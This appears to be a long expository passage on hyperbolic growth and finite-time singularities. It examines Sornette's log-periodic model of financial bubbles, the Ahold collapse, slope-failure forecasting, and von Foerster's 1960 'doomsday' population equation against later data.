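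A population that grows hyperbolically resembles the sphere. The equation gives a finite number of people for every date before the critical time t_c, and it describes no population at t_c itself. A question about what life would be like at the singularity therefore has no answer in the model. The date, however, is a meaningful number. It is the limit of the dates at which the population reaches larger and larger sizes. If x starts at x₀ and grows as x₀(1 − t/t_c)^(−1/ε), it reaches a size X at the time

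t_X = t_c [1 − (x₀/X)^ε]

So t_c approximates the date of reaching any sufficiently large size, and how large is sufficient depends on ε. At an initial growth rate of 2 percent a year, hundredfold growth takes 49.5 of the 50 years to the critical time if ε = 1, but only about 185 of the 500 years if ε = 0.1. When ε = 0.1, the population must grow by a factor of 10²⁰ before the elapsed time comes within 1 percent of t_c. If a limit stops it at a hundred times its starting size, it leaves the curve more than 300 years before t_c.

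### Laws that hold in the middle

The mathematician Grigory Barenblatt gave the name "intermediate asymptotics" to laws that hold after the details of a system's start have faded but while the system is still far from its final state.

The blast wave of a bomb is the classic example. Its radius is about (Et²/ρ)^(1/5), where E is the energy released, ρ is the density of the air and t is the time since detonation. The formula gives an infinite speed at t = 0, but this is not a concern because the formula leaves out the size and mass of the bomb, which matter at the beginning. It also leaves out the pressure p of the surrounding air, which matters once the radius is comparable with (E/p)^(1/3), about a kilometre for the first atomic bomb. Between these two stages the formula is very accurate. From photographs of the 1945 Trinity test, Geoffrey Taylor found that the fireball grew from about 20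 metres to 185 metres between 0.24 and 62 thousandths of a second. The formula predicts growth by a factor of 9.2, and the measured factor was 9.3.

*Sixth-order parabolic equation on an interval* (2024) computes how a narrow hump of liquid spreads in a thin film between two walls. The hump comes closest to a simple scaling law between 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ units of time, a 500-fold range. Before that, the shape of the hump matters, and afterwards the finite length of the film does. One can estimate in advance, from the equation and the length, when the film will depart from the law. *Intermediate Asymptotics of the Capillary-Driven Thin Film Equation* (2012) reports that a related film without walls approaches one universal shape from any starting profile with a finite volume, but notes that such convergence is often hard to prove.

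A law of this kind can also end at a finite date. Barenblatt, Bertsch and colleagues, in *Self-Similar Intermediate Asymptotics for a Degenerate Parabolic Filtration-Absorption Equation*, study a mound of groundwater in cracked rock that soaks up part of the water as the level falls. Near the end, the half-width of the mound shrinks as

B(t_c − t)^μ, with μ = (c − 1)/(2c − 3)

where c measures the absorption and B is a constant. This holds for c above 1.5. At exactly 1.5 the mound shrinks exponentially and never quite disappears, so a small error in c can decide whether there is a critical time at all.

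Barenblatt and colleagues then simulated two mounds with c = 1.75, for which μ should be 1.5. One started as a flat block with smooth edges, the other as a lopsided heap. Both approached the same symmetrical shape, with measured exponents of 1.499 and 1.503. But the block vanished at time 0.345 and the heap at time 1.138, and the constant B was 3.73 for the block and 0.63 for the heap. The equation therefore determined the form of the collapse, while the starting shape determined its time and scale. These results come from simulations, and the equation has other solutions in which the edges of the mound stay put, so Barenblatt and colleagues only conjecture that theirs are the physical ones. It is common for the starting conditions to keep some influence in this way. *Predictive Renormalization-Group Theory of Universality Classes in Nonlinear Systems* (2026) explains that in another of Barenblatt's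 problems, the width of the initial distribution never drops out of the late solution.

### When a blow-up is evidence of a coming change

A blow-up is good evidence of a change of regime when researchers know why growth speeds itself up from something other than the fitted curve. Rayleigh derived the collapse of his cavity from the conservation of energy, so he had a reason to trust the equation at sizes nobody had measured. The law should also have held while the quantity, or the time left before the singularity, changed by a large factor, as the law of the blast wave did. Otherwise the data may still reflect the starting conditions.

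The forecaster also needs to know which effects the equation leaves out and how they grow as t_c approaches. Sometimes the theory itself can be used to work this out. Mean field theory treats each atom in a magnet as if only the average pull of the others acted on it, and so ignores fluctuations. Vitaly Ginzburg used the theory to estimate the size of those fluctuations and found that they are too large to ignore close to the critical temperature. Batterman remarks that the theory in effect "predicts its own failure". Near that temperature, it gives an exponent of 1/2 for the magnetisation, while experiments give about 0.325. Similarly, someone who knows how gas pressure rises in a collapsing bubble can calculate the radius at which it will stop the wall.

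A curve merely fitted to data has none of this support. In Ord's example, a quantity grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite. A modeller who assumes hyperbolic growth would estimate the time left until the singularity by dividing the current growth rate by the speed at which that rate is rising. At month 10 the growth rate is 100 percent a month and rising by 10 points a month, so the singularity seems to be 10 months away, in month 20. At month 20 it seems to be in month 40. The fit can look good each time, but the predicted month is always twice the current one, and a predicted date that keeps receding is a reason to doubt the equation.

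Even a sound case settles less than it seems to. Let a brake act on hyperbolic growth, so that

dx/dt = 0.02x²(1 − x/K)

where K is a ceiling, the level that x cannot exceed, and t is in years. Starting from x = 1, the equation without the brake becomes infinite in year 50. The percentage growth rate of the braked version is highest when x reaches K/2.

| Ceiling K | Size in year 25 | Year of fastest growth | Growth rate at that moment |
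|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.77 | 51.0 | 5% a year |
| 100 | 1.97 | 51.3 | 50% a year |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 50.2 | 500% a year |

The date of the infinity predicts the date of the peak well in all three cases, but it does not predict the severity, which differs by a factor of 100. In year 25 an observer could hardly tell a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000. The date is this reliable only because the example assumes that ε is exactly 1, that the forecaster knows the initial growth rate, and that no shock intervenes.

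The kind of change depends on what limits growth. In the equation above, x levels off just below K. If growth uses up a stock that does not renew itself, x can overshoot and collapse. If the limit is on the speed of growth, as the speed of elastic waves limits how fast a crack can spread through a solid, x would keep rising at a steady pace. While the limit's effect is still too small to measure, all three cases follow nearly the same curve, so a forecaster can tell them apart only by studying what limits growth.

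## Sornette's reading: the critical time as the end of a regime

Sornette expects a change of regime at the critical time or shortly before it. In their study of world population, Johansen and Sornette write that singularities do not exist in nature, but that they "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Friction and the finite size of the system keep every quantity finite. Johansen and Sornette think that these effects make the transition less abrupt but do not prevent it. Their example is Euler's disk, which still comes to a stop.

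The equation must fail by t_c, but this doesn't imply that the failure is an important event or happens close to t_c. Sornette and Cauwels note that economists usually discard a model that has no solution after some date, whereas they themselves consider the breakdown the most useful thing the model provides.

What counts as a change of regime also varies. For share prices, Sornette accepts a crash, a slower correction or just a levelling off. For earthquakes, Sammis and Sornette claim only that a large one becomes possible at the critical time, and that its date may depend on how the rupture starts. A successful forecast proves less when more outcomes count as a change of regime.

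### Why the price accelerates as a crash becomes likelier

Sornette's best-known application is a model of financial bubbles that he built with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit around 2000. *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) derives the model again and answers its critics.

The model has two kinds of investor. Noise traders imitate one another, and their herding can end in a rush to sell. Rational investors know this and stay in the market only if the price rises fast enough to pay them for the risk. Let h be the hazard rate, which is the probability of a crash per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Let κ be the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy, and let μ be the growth rate of the price as long as there is no crash. During a short time dt, an investor gains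 μdt if nothing happens and loses κ with probability h dt. The model assumes that these balance on average, so

μ = κh

If a crash would destroy 25 percent of the price and has a 4 percent chance of happening this month, the price must rise by 1 percent this month. The price therefore rises faster as a crash becomes more likely.

Next, the model assumes that herding makes the hazard rate grow as a power law:

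h = b(t_c − t)^(m−1), with m between 0 and 1

where b is a positive constant. The hazard rate becomes infinite at t_c. Since the growth rate of the price is κh, adding up the growth gives the logarithm of the price:

log p = A − (κb/m)(t_c − t)^m

Because m lies between 0 and 1, the price reaches the finite value e^A at t_c with an infinite slope. If m were above 1, the hazard rate would fall towards zero as t approached t_c.

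A bubble can also reach t_c without a crash. The chance of this is e^(−H), where H is the sum of all the hazard from the start to t_c, and H is finite when m is positive. The logarithm of the price rise over the whole bubble is κH, so the chance of no crash is

(price at t_c / price at the start)^(−1/κ)

If the price doubles and a crash would cut it by a quarter, this chance is 2^(−4), or 1 in 16. If a crash would cut it by half, the chance is 1 in 4. The table shows a two-year bubble in which the price doubles, with κ at 25 percent and m at 1/2.

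| Time left until t_c | Price | Chance of a crash in the next week, if none has happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.00 | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 1.23 | 1.9% |
| 1 month | 1.74 | 6.7% |
| 1 week | 1.87 | 24% |
| None | 2.00 | |

The last week is by far the most dangerous for a bubble that survives until then, but few bubbles in the example do. Half crash in the first ten and a half months, and only about 2 in 100 crash in the final week. The model is therefore consistent with a crash a year before t_c, or with no crash at all. The risk peaks at t_c, but investors should not expect the crash on that date.

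The t_c in this hazard rate is built into the formula, unlike the movable singularity of a hyperbolic growth equation. The singular hazard is an assumption about how herding develops. *Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior* (2016) describes it as postulated, then offers a derivation from percolation theory, the mathematics of how small clusters join into large ones.

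### Oscillations that speed up

Prices in a bubble swing up and down as they rise. Sornette's full formula, the log-periodic power law, adds a wave to the smooth curve:

log p = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω log(t_c − t) − φ)

Here B is negative and replaces −κb/m, C sets the size of the wave, ω its frequency, and φ its starting point. The cosine repeats each time the remaining time, t_c − t, shrinks by the factor λ = e^(2π/ω), because log(t_c − t) then falls by 2π/ω. If λ is 2, for example, the peaks could come 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before t_c. A forecaster who has seen only the first three peaks, 8 and then 4 months apart, can work out that the later gaps add up to 4 months, which puts t_c 4 months after the third peak. The waves therefore contain information about t_c that the smooth curve lacks.

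Sornette and Cauwels offer two explanations for the waves. One is that traders, like other people, form groups within groups, with sizes of roughly 3 to 5, 9 to 15 and 30 to 45, so imitation spreads in steps from one level to the next. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* explains that the hazard rate becomes log-periodic if the network of traders has a symmetry of this kind. The other explanation, which needs no hierarchy, is that value investors sell when the price is far above what they think the asset is worth, while trend followers buy because the price has been rising. Ide and Sornette assume that both kinds of trader react more than proportionally to large deviations, and show that the resulting swings speed up as the price accelerates.

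Group sizes that grow by a factor of 3 to 4 would suggest an ω between about 4.5 and 5.7. Sornette and colleagues use ω = 10 as a typical value in their tests, which gives a λ of only 1.87. They explain the higher frequencies as harmonics, waves at two or three times a basic frequency. That is possible, but it means the observed frequencies do little to test the explanation.

### Ahold and the critical zone

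Ahold, a Dutch supermarket company, grew very fast by buying other chains. Under Cees van der Hoeven, who became chief executive in 1993, its yearly sales rose from about 10 billion euros to almost 63 billion in ten years. Its share price fell from 35 euros in 2001 to about 10 at the end of 2002. On 24 February 2003, amid an accounting scandal at its American subsidiary U.S. Foodservice, the share price fell 63 percent in one day, to 3.6 euros.

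Broekstra, Sornette and Zhou, in *Bubble, Critical Zone and the Crash of Royal Ahold*, suppose that higher sales led Ahold to make more acquisitions, so that the growth rate of sales rose with sales, which gives hyperbolic growth. They fitted the curve A + B(t_c − t)^m, with a negative m, to quarterly sales from 1991 to March 2001, and found a critical time of 20 May 2002, nine months before the one-day fall. They repeated the fit with a yearly cycle added, because the last quarter is always the strongest, and with other data.

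| Data | Critical time, smooth curve | Critical time, with a yearly cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly sales | 20 May 2002 | 29 April 2002 |
| Quarterly earnings | 28 September 2002 | 2 August 2004 |
| Share price up to July 1997 | 19 June 2004 | |

Broekstra and colleagues did this analysis after the collapse. The date estimated from sales stays in 2002 when they leave out the latest data, but the date estimated from earnings shifts. They warn that none of the dates is a precise forecast. An analyst in 2001 could not have known that sales would give a better date than earnings or the share price.

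In October 2003 Ahold published corrected sales figures for 2000 and 2001. In Broekstra and colleagues' chart, these figures and those for 2002 lie on the straight line that fits the logarithm of sales from 1995 to 1999, which corresponds to steady growth of about 25 percent a year. The last acceleration in the reported sales was therefore a product of false accounts, and the fitted series seems to include more than a year of them. The corrected sales also did not change regime in 2002. The share price collapsed, but it had stopped growing faster than exponentially in July 1997.

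Broekstra and colleagues call the interval between the end of the acceleration and the crash a "critical zone". They introduced it because crashes in earlier studies did not immediately follow the top of the bubble. The zone usually lasts for weeks or months, and rarely for years. At Ahold, it lasted more than five years, during which the share price swung widely.

They explain the zone with a model of opinion by the physicist Wolfgang Weidlich. Let y be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone wants to sell to 1 if everyone wants to buy, and let c measure the pressure to conform. Leaving out the investors' private views, the model is

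dy/dt = sinh(cy) − y cosh(cy)

When y is small, the right side is approximately (c − 1)y, so a small majority fades if c is below 1 and grows exponentially if c is above 1. The logarithm of the price rises at a rate proportional to y. When c is above 1, it therefore also grows exponentially at first, and the price grows as the exponential of an exponential. Once nearly everyone is buying, y levels off and the price grows at a constant percentage rate.

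Like the solution of dx/dt = x log x, the price in this early phase has no finite-time singularity. Broekstra and colleagues remark that such growth is hard to distinguish from a power law that ends in a singularity. If so, a good power-law fit does not show that a critical time exists.

The critical zone appears when Broekstra and colleagues add investors' private views to the model. If the pressure to conform is strong and many investors privately doubt the majority, y swings ever more widely until it locks into one extreme. That extreme can be universal selling, which gives a crash, or, from a different starting point, universal buying. To reproduce Ahold's history, they changed the parameters by hand at the points in the simulation representing mid-1997 and the end of that year. The simulation shows how a long unstable period could arise, but it doesn't test whether investors in Ahold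 behaved this way.

### The quarrel over the fits

James Feigenbaum, an economist at the University of Iowa, questioned whether the log-periodic waves exist. If a price follows the formula, its daily changes should also follow a log-periodic pattern. Testing the daily changes is stricter than fitting the price itself, because a price that moves at random also makes long swings that resemble waves. Feigenbaum's *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* applies this test to the S&P 500 share index before the crash of October 1987. On data from 1980 to 1986, without the last year before the crash, the log-periodic term was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

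In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen object that Feigenbaum discarded the most informative data. Their own forecasts used prices up to a few months before t_c, and they would not have tried to forecast from a year away. They admit that they had not yet published a precise forecasting method. The objection is fair, since a signal that grows towards t_c is weakest far from it. But it also means the evidence for the waves comes mainly from the final months, and in the older studies the researchers chose which data to fit after they knew when the crash had come.

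Brée, Challet and Peirano argue in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010) that the formula is "sloppy", meaning that some combinations of its seven parameters can change a great deal while the fit hardly gets worse. Very different values of t_c may therefore fit the same noisy prices about equally well.

Sornette and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't rely on a single best fit. They start the search from many places, fit many periods with different starting dates, keep all the good solutions, and report a range of dates. They tested this method on 200 artificial price series generated from the formula, with random noise added and the true t_c at day 300. Using the first 240 days, the method put t_c at day 296 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days. So it can recover a critical time when there is one, but the test can't show that real markets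 follow the formula, because the artificial prices were generated from it.

Another objection concerns the model's logic. The price has to rise, on average, at the rate κh, and a probability can't be negative, so the fitted curve should never fall. Its slope has a part from the smooth trend and a part from the wave, and the trend always wins only if

m|B| ≥ |C|√(m² + ω²)

Because ω is usually much larger than m, even a small wave can violate this condition. Sornette and colleagues' artificial prices, with m = 0.7, B = −0.1, C = 0.02 and ω = 10, violate it because the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.20. David Brée and Nathan Joseph pointed out that fitted prices fall for part of the time in many published fits, and concluded that the balance of risk and reward cannot drive most of these bubbles. Sornette and colleagues call this point "well taken and convincing", and suggest that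 some bubbles obey the condition and others don't. The formula can then still describe bubbles that break the condition, but its derivation no longer applies to them, and neither does the reason it gave to expect a crash near t_c.

The fit also depends on the period chosen. Sornette and colleagues fitted the basic formula to the S&P 500 from 1980 to September 1987, and it went out of step with prices in the last two years. A fit starting in July 1985 matched those two years but not the earlier ones. A more elaborate formula with extra parameters matched the whole period. They take this as a reason to use the elaborate version for long periods, though a sceptic could see it as a sign that some version of the formula will fit almost any long rise.

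Even by Sornette's count, bubbles precede only some of the largest drops. Sornette and colleagues cite a study of 49 exceptionally large drops in financial markets, of which 25 followed a bubble, 22 followed outside news, and two were part of Japan's long decline in the 1990s. They say about two-thirds of the drops came from within the market, but 25 out of 49 is about half. The share is higher only for stock market indices, at 19 out of 31. Sornette later introduced the term "dragon kings" for such extreme events, which are larger than the pattern of smaller events would suggest because a different mechanism produces them.

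### Forecasts sealed in advance

The best way to answer the charge of choosing fits after the event is to publicly commit to forecasts before it. In November 2009, Sornette's Financial Crisis Observatory at ETH Zurich began writing each forecast in a secret file and publishing the file's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The team released the files six months later. The secrecy prevented the forecasts from influencing the market, and the fingerprints prevented the team from revising forecasts or quietly dropping the failures.

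*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment's first round, which covered four assets. By the team's own assessment, the Brazilian share index and gold changed regime within the predicted periods. An index of European corporate bonds had changed just before the forecast, and cotton showed no clear change. The team looked for moderate corrections because crashes like the one in 1987 happen only once or twice a decade.

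Two successes in four forecasts are hard to judge without knowing how often a random forecast would succeed. The team set out to test whether their forecasts were better than chance, but they put off defining success. One of their four measures was the largest fall after the forecast, and volatile assets usually fall at some point in six months. Another, the "bubble index", measures how well the log-periodic formula fits the prices, so it isn't independent evidence for the formula.

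The second round, described in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), covered seven bubbles and gave dates for four. The third, in November 2010, covered 27 assets and gave dates for 25. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) scored the results on a scale from −1 to 1 that they call "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 dated forecasts scored 1, and three scored −1.

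This result is less impressive than it looks because most of the prices fell at about the same time. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data used in the forecasts. They included share indices from London to Hong Kong, copper, silver, sugar and the Australian dollar. Woodard and colleagues mark these common falls in their results. The 25 forecasts are therefore closer to one forecast about world markets than to 25 separate tests. The scoring was also generous in places. The FTSE 100 index received the top mark, although its period of most likely dates began only on 27 November and the correction fell within a second, wider range.

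Sornette and Cauwels also point to individual successes. In June 2005 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou warned that the American housing market would change radically by mid-2006, and prices peaked early that year. Forecasts for oil in 2008 and the Swiss franc in 2011 also proved accurate. Sornette's group made these forecasts in advance, but Sornette and Cauwels chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how often the method gives false alarms. The first and third rounds of the experiment are better evidence. They suggest that the method can identify markets that have risen unusually fast and may soon fall, but they do not establish that it can date the fall better than a simpler rule, such as expecting a correction after any steep rise.

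Applications to AI shares have not yet provided a better test. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) combines the formula with measures of hype and investor mood into a bubble score, and trains a neural network to forecast the score over the next five trading days. Because the score itself depends on the log-periodic fit, an accurate forecast of it wouldn't show that prices change regime at t_c. The paper also warns that between 2018 and 2022, a company such as Nvidia may have had faster-than-exponential price growth that its earnings justified. This need not contradict Sornette and Cauwels, who define a bubble as growth that can't continue, whether or not the price is too high. But under that definition, the change of regime could simply be a successful company starting to grow more slowly.

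*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of the evidence for an AI bubble, treats the log-periodic model as a guide to the risk of a crash, not its date. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) uses a different kind of test and points out a problem with standard tests, which assume that price swings have a constant typical size. Large swings in Nvidia and Broadcom shares come in bursts. A burst late in a rise could also mislead a method that looks for accelerating waves.

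### Rocks and slopes

Materials under stress are better for studying critical times, because researchers understand the feedback better and can clearly tell when a slope has collapsed. Cracks weaken a rock, which puts more stress on the parts that remain, so more cracks form. As a sample breaks under load, this cracking is audible as a rising rate of clicks. Johansen and Sornette argue that the sum of all the clicks gives a better forecast than studying individual clicks in detail, since the final break depends on how the cracks interact.

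For earthquakes, Sammis and Sornette describe a similar sum, which adds up the square roots of the energies of the moderate shocks in a region. Before some large earthquakes, this sum follows A + B(t_c − t)^m with m at about 0.3, the same curve as the smooth part of the bubble formula. They also report that Guy Ouillon and Sornette tested the idea on rockbursts, the violent collapses of rock in deep South African mines, and found accelerating activity and waves with a λ close to 2. However, Ouillon and Sornette worked from catalogues of past events, and their test of an improved method on the largest rockburst was preliminary. Earthquake prediction has a poor record. At Parkfield in California, the earlier large earthquakes had come about 21 years apart on average, but when Sammis and Sornette wrote, almost 35 years had passed since the last one.

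Engineers who monitor unstable slopes use the simplest version of the idea. If the speed of the slope grows hyperbolically, as 1/(t_c − t), its reciprocal falls in a straight line that reaches zero at t_c, so they can estimate t_c by extending the line and update the estimate each day. At the Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah, managers who had watched a slope accelerate for weeks evacuated the pit in April 2013, hours before one of the largest mining landslides on record, and nobody was hurt. They had direct measurements of the moving rock and independent reasons to think it would fall. Even with direct measurements, the predicted date can pass without a landslide, because slopes often accelerate after heavy rain and then slow down again.

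## World population: a predicted infinity whose date has passed

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbolic equation to two thousand years of population estimates, and in that equation the population becomes infinite on that day. The actual population a month before the date was about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

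### The doomsday equation

Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot assumed the reverse for human beings. People communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and find better techniques, which raises its growth rate. With N for the number of people and a₀ and k as constants, they wrote

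dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with ε = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t_c − t)^k

where K combines the two constants. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit at t_c = 2026.87, K = 179 billion and k = 0.99. Because k is so close to 1, the population in any year is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left.

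The fitted date, 2026.87, had an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, so the fit could not single out a day. The date does fall in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said the exact day was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

One day before the critical time, the equation gives 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land. Von Foerster and his students wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". The equation also fails in the distant past. For fun, the three calculated when it gives a population of one person, and got about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

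Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the three defended their mathematics in reply, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Their forecast described what would happen if growth continued as before, and they did not expect the population to become infinite. Their article proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold families to just over two children, for example through heavy taxes on larger families. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to limit their numbers before the planet's limits forced them to.

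### A forecast that held for thirty years

The table compares the equation's values with United Nations mid-year estimates, in billions. The last two columns give the average growth rate since the row above.

| Year | Equation | Actual | Growth, equation | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.0% a year | 1.9% a year |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.2% a year | 1.5% a year |
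| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 7.0% a year | 1.2% a year |

For three decades the equation underestimated the world population. The population reached 4 billion in 1974, for which the equation gives 3.56 billion, and 5 billion in 1987, for which it gives 4.72 billion. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who looked back on the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. He writes that hyperbolic growth did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating the population in the 1960s and 1970s.

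The curve and the real population crossed in about 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern attributes that date to Gibbs, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still slightly above the curve in 1994. The difference is within the error of the estimates.

The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. That was only three years after the 1960 article appeared. The equation gives 1.6 percent for 1963, so the real population was growing faster than the curve and pulled ahead of it. The curve didn't catch up until the 1990s, so anyone who compared only population sizes before then would have missed the slowdown.

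A forecaster who watched the growth rate would have noticed the change sooner. In the doomsday equation, the time left until the singularity is 0.99 divided by the current growth rate. The 1963 rate gives 43 years, so the critical time is 2006. The average rate of the 1990s gives a critical time of about 2060, and the average rate from 2000 to 2020 gives about 2090. The critical time moved back by more years than had passed, so the population had left the hyperbola.

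### A later date from a longer record

In 2001 Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with United Nations population figures up to 1998. They also used the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output since the year 0, and share indices, including a reconstruction of the Dow Jones back to 1790. They concluded that population and the economy were heading for a singularity at the same time, in 2052 give or take ten years.

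The date depends strongly on the method.

| Data and curve | Critical time |
|---|---|
| Population to 1958, von Foerster's equation | 2027 ± 5.5 |
| Population to 1998, simple power law | 2078 |
| Population to 1998, with log-periodic waves | 2056, or 2079 in a second solution |
| The same, after varying the data | 2052 ± 10 |
| Dow Jones, simple power law | 2068 |
| Dow Jones, with log-periodic waves | 2053 |

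Johansen and Sornette got the ten-year margin by fitting the wavy curve to eight versions of the population data, most of them missing a few points from one end. The margin does not account for the choice of curve, and the simple fit gives 2078 instead. They admit that the simple fits leave the date very uncertain. When they fixed the critical time at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the acceleration, though later dates matched recent decades better and early centuries worse. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of von Foerster's equation, reports a reasonable fit even with a singularity in about 2100.

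Seven of the eight versions roughly agreed. The estimate of 2052 leaves out the eighth, which stopped in 1970 and gave a clearly different result. It was the only version with no data from after the peak in growth, so the later date may be partly due to the slowdown. Fitting a hyperbola to a population whose growth has begun to slow gives a later date for the infinity.

The agreement between population and the economy is also weaker than it looks. For world output, Johansen and Sornette tried critical times of 2040, 2050 and 2060 rather than estimating one, and found that each matched the data "quite satisfactorily". The date of 2053 for the Dow Jones comes from a more elaborate formula. They discarded most of its solutions because the parameters fell outside the range they had found in earlier studies of crashes.

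### Was the peak in growth a rounding?

Johansen and Sornette knew that the population growth rate had already peaked in 1970, at 2.1 percent a year by their data. They interpreted the peak as the effect of finite size and friction, which round off the singularity. The peak came about 80 years before the critical time, and they considered the transition sharp because 80 years is only 4 percent of the two thousand years in their record.

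But a percentage of the total time is a poor measure for a hyperbola, because most of the growth comes in the last few percent of that time. Johansen and Sornette's central estimates are a critical time of 2052 and an exponent of about −1.35, so the growth rate of the smooth curve is 1.35 divided by the number of years left until 2052.

| Year | Growth rate on the 2001 curve |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.6% a year |
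| 2000 | 2.6% a year |
| 2014 | 3.6% a year |
| 2042 | 13.5% a year |
| 2051 | 135% a year |

The actual growth rate never rose above 2.3 percent. The population doubled fewer than four times between the year 0 and 1970, from roughly 300 million to 3.7 billion, and the United Nations does not expect it to double twice more. Friction stops a spinning disc in about the last ten-thousandth of its run, whereas the population left its curve eighty years before the predicted infinity, with a twenty-fifth of the time remaining. Eighty years is a human lifetime, and long enough for the population to double more than twice at the 1970 growth rate.

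Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, writes the rounding into the equation. He finds hyperbolic growth from about 1700 towards a singularity in 2030, and replaces the time left, 2030 − t, with

√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

This never falls below 32 years, so the population reaches a finite peak in 2030. The formula follows the size of the population reasonably well, but it implies that the growth rate peaked in 1998, at 1.6 percent a year. The true maximum came some thirty years earlier and was higher. The formula also puts the population peak about half a century before the one the United Nations projects.

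*Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2014) confirms that the population grew faster than exponentially until the mid-1960s and more slowly than exponentially after that. In the last decade of the data, growth was close to a steady 1.0 percent a year, less than a third of the rate on the 2001 curve. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which the paper uses as a stand-in for technology, kept accelerating until 1990. The paper's model joins the two quantities in a single feedback, but they stopped accelerating about 25 years apart, which is hard to reconcile with one shared critical time.

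### The Dow Jones forecasts

Johansen and Sornette also used their fit to the Dow Jones to forecast the index, which stood at around 11,000 at the beginning of 2000. The extended curve reached 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking numbers close to the singularity with "a hand-full of salt".

The Dow ended 2018 at about 23,300 and 2020 at about 30,600. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the early forecast was three to four years too soon. That is a respectable result for a forecast made two decades ahead, and much better than the forecast of 100,000 by 2020 in a book from the same period that Johansen and Sornette cite.

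The forecast for 2026 is the better test because it required the index's growth to accelerate to about 15 percent a year. At the end of 2025 the Dow was near 48,000, less than half the forecast. Steady growth of 6 percent a year from 2000 would have taken it to about 33,000 in 2019 and 50,000 in 2026. That rate is easy to choose in hindsight, but the index's path since 2000 can be explained without faster-than-exponential growth.

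### Why more people once meant faster growth

Von Foerster had only a loose argument for his feedback. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave it a precise form, which Johansen and Sornette summarise. Let L be the number of people and A the level of technology, and let total output be

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

where Y₀ is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Because 1 − α is below 1, doubling the number of people with the same technology less than doubles output. Kremer assumes that output per person always stays at the subsistence level, since any surplus feeds more children. Y is then proportional to L, and solving for L gives

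L ∝ A^((1−α)/α)

The population can therefore grow only as technology improves. Kremer also assumes that everyone has the same chance of a useful idea and that ideas build on earlier ones, so technology grows at a percentage rate BL, with B constant. Putting the two together gives

dL/dt = ((1−α)/α) B L²

This is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, and von Foerster's fit had given 1.01.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. He also compared regions that the sea had separated, which gave him evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. When the sea separated them, Eurasia and Africa together had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and technology advanced faster where there were more people.

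Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, also thinks the good fit may reflect a real feedback. He told the Austrian press agency in an interview that the equation matches the data unusually well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century (*Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Tiroler Tageszeitung).

### How the feedback broke

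Kremer's model assumes that every gain in output leads to more people. Once incomes rose well above subsistence, people chose to have fewer children. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. The usual reasons, according to IBTimes UK, are easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. Ideas continued to raise output, but higher output no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop between population and ideas.

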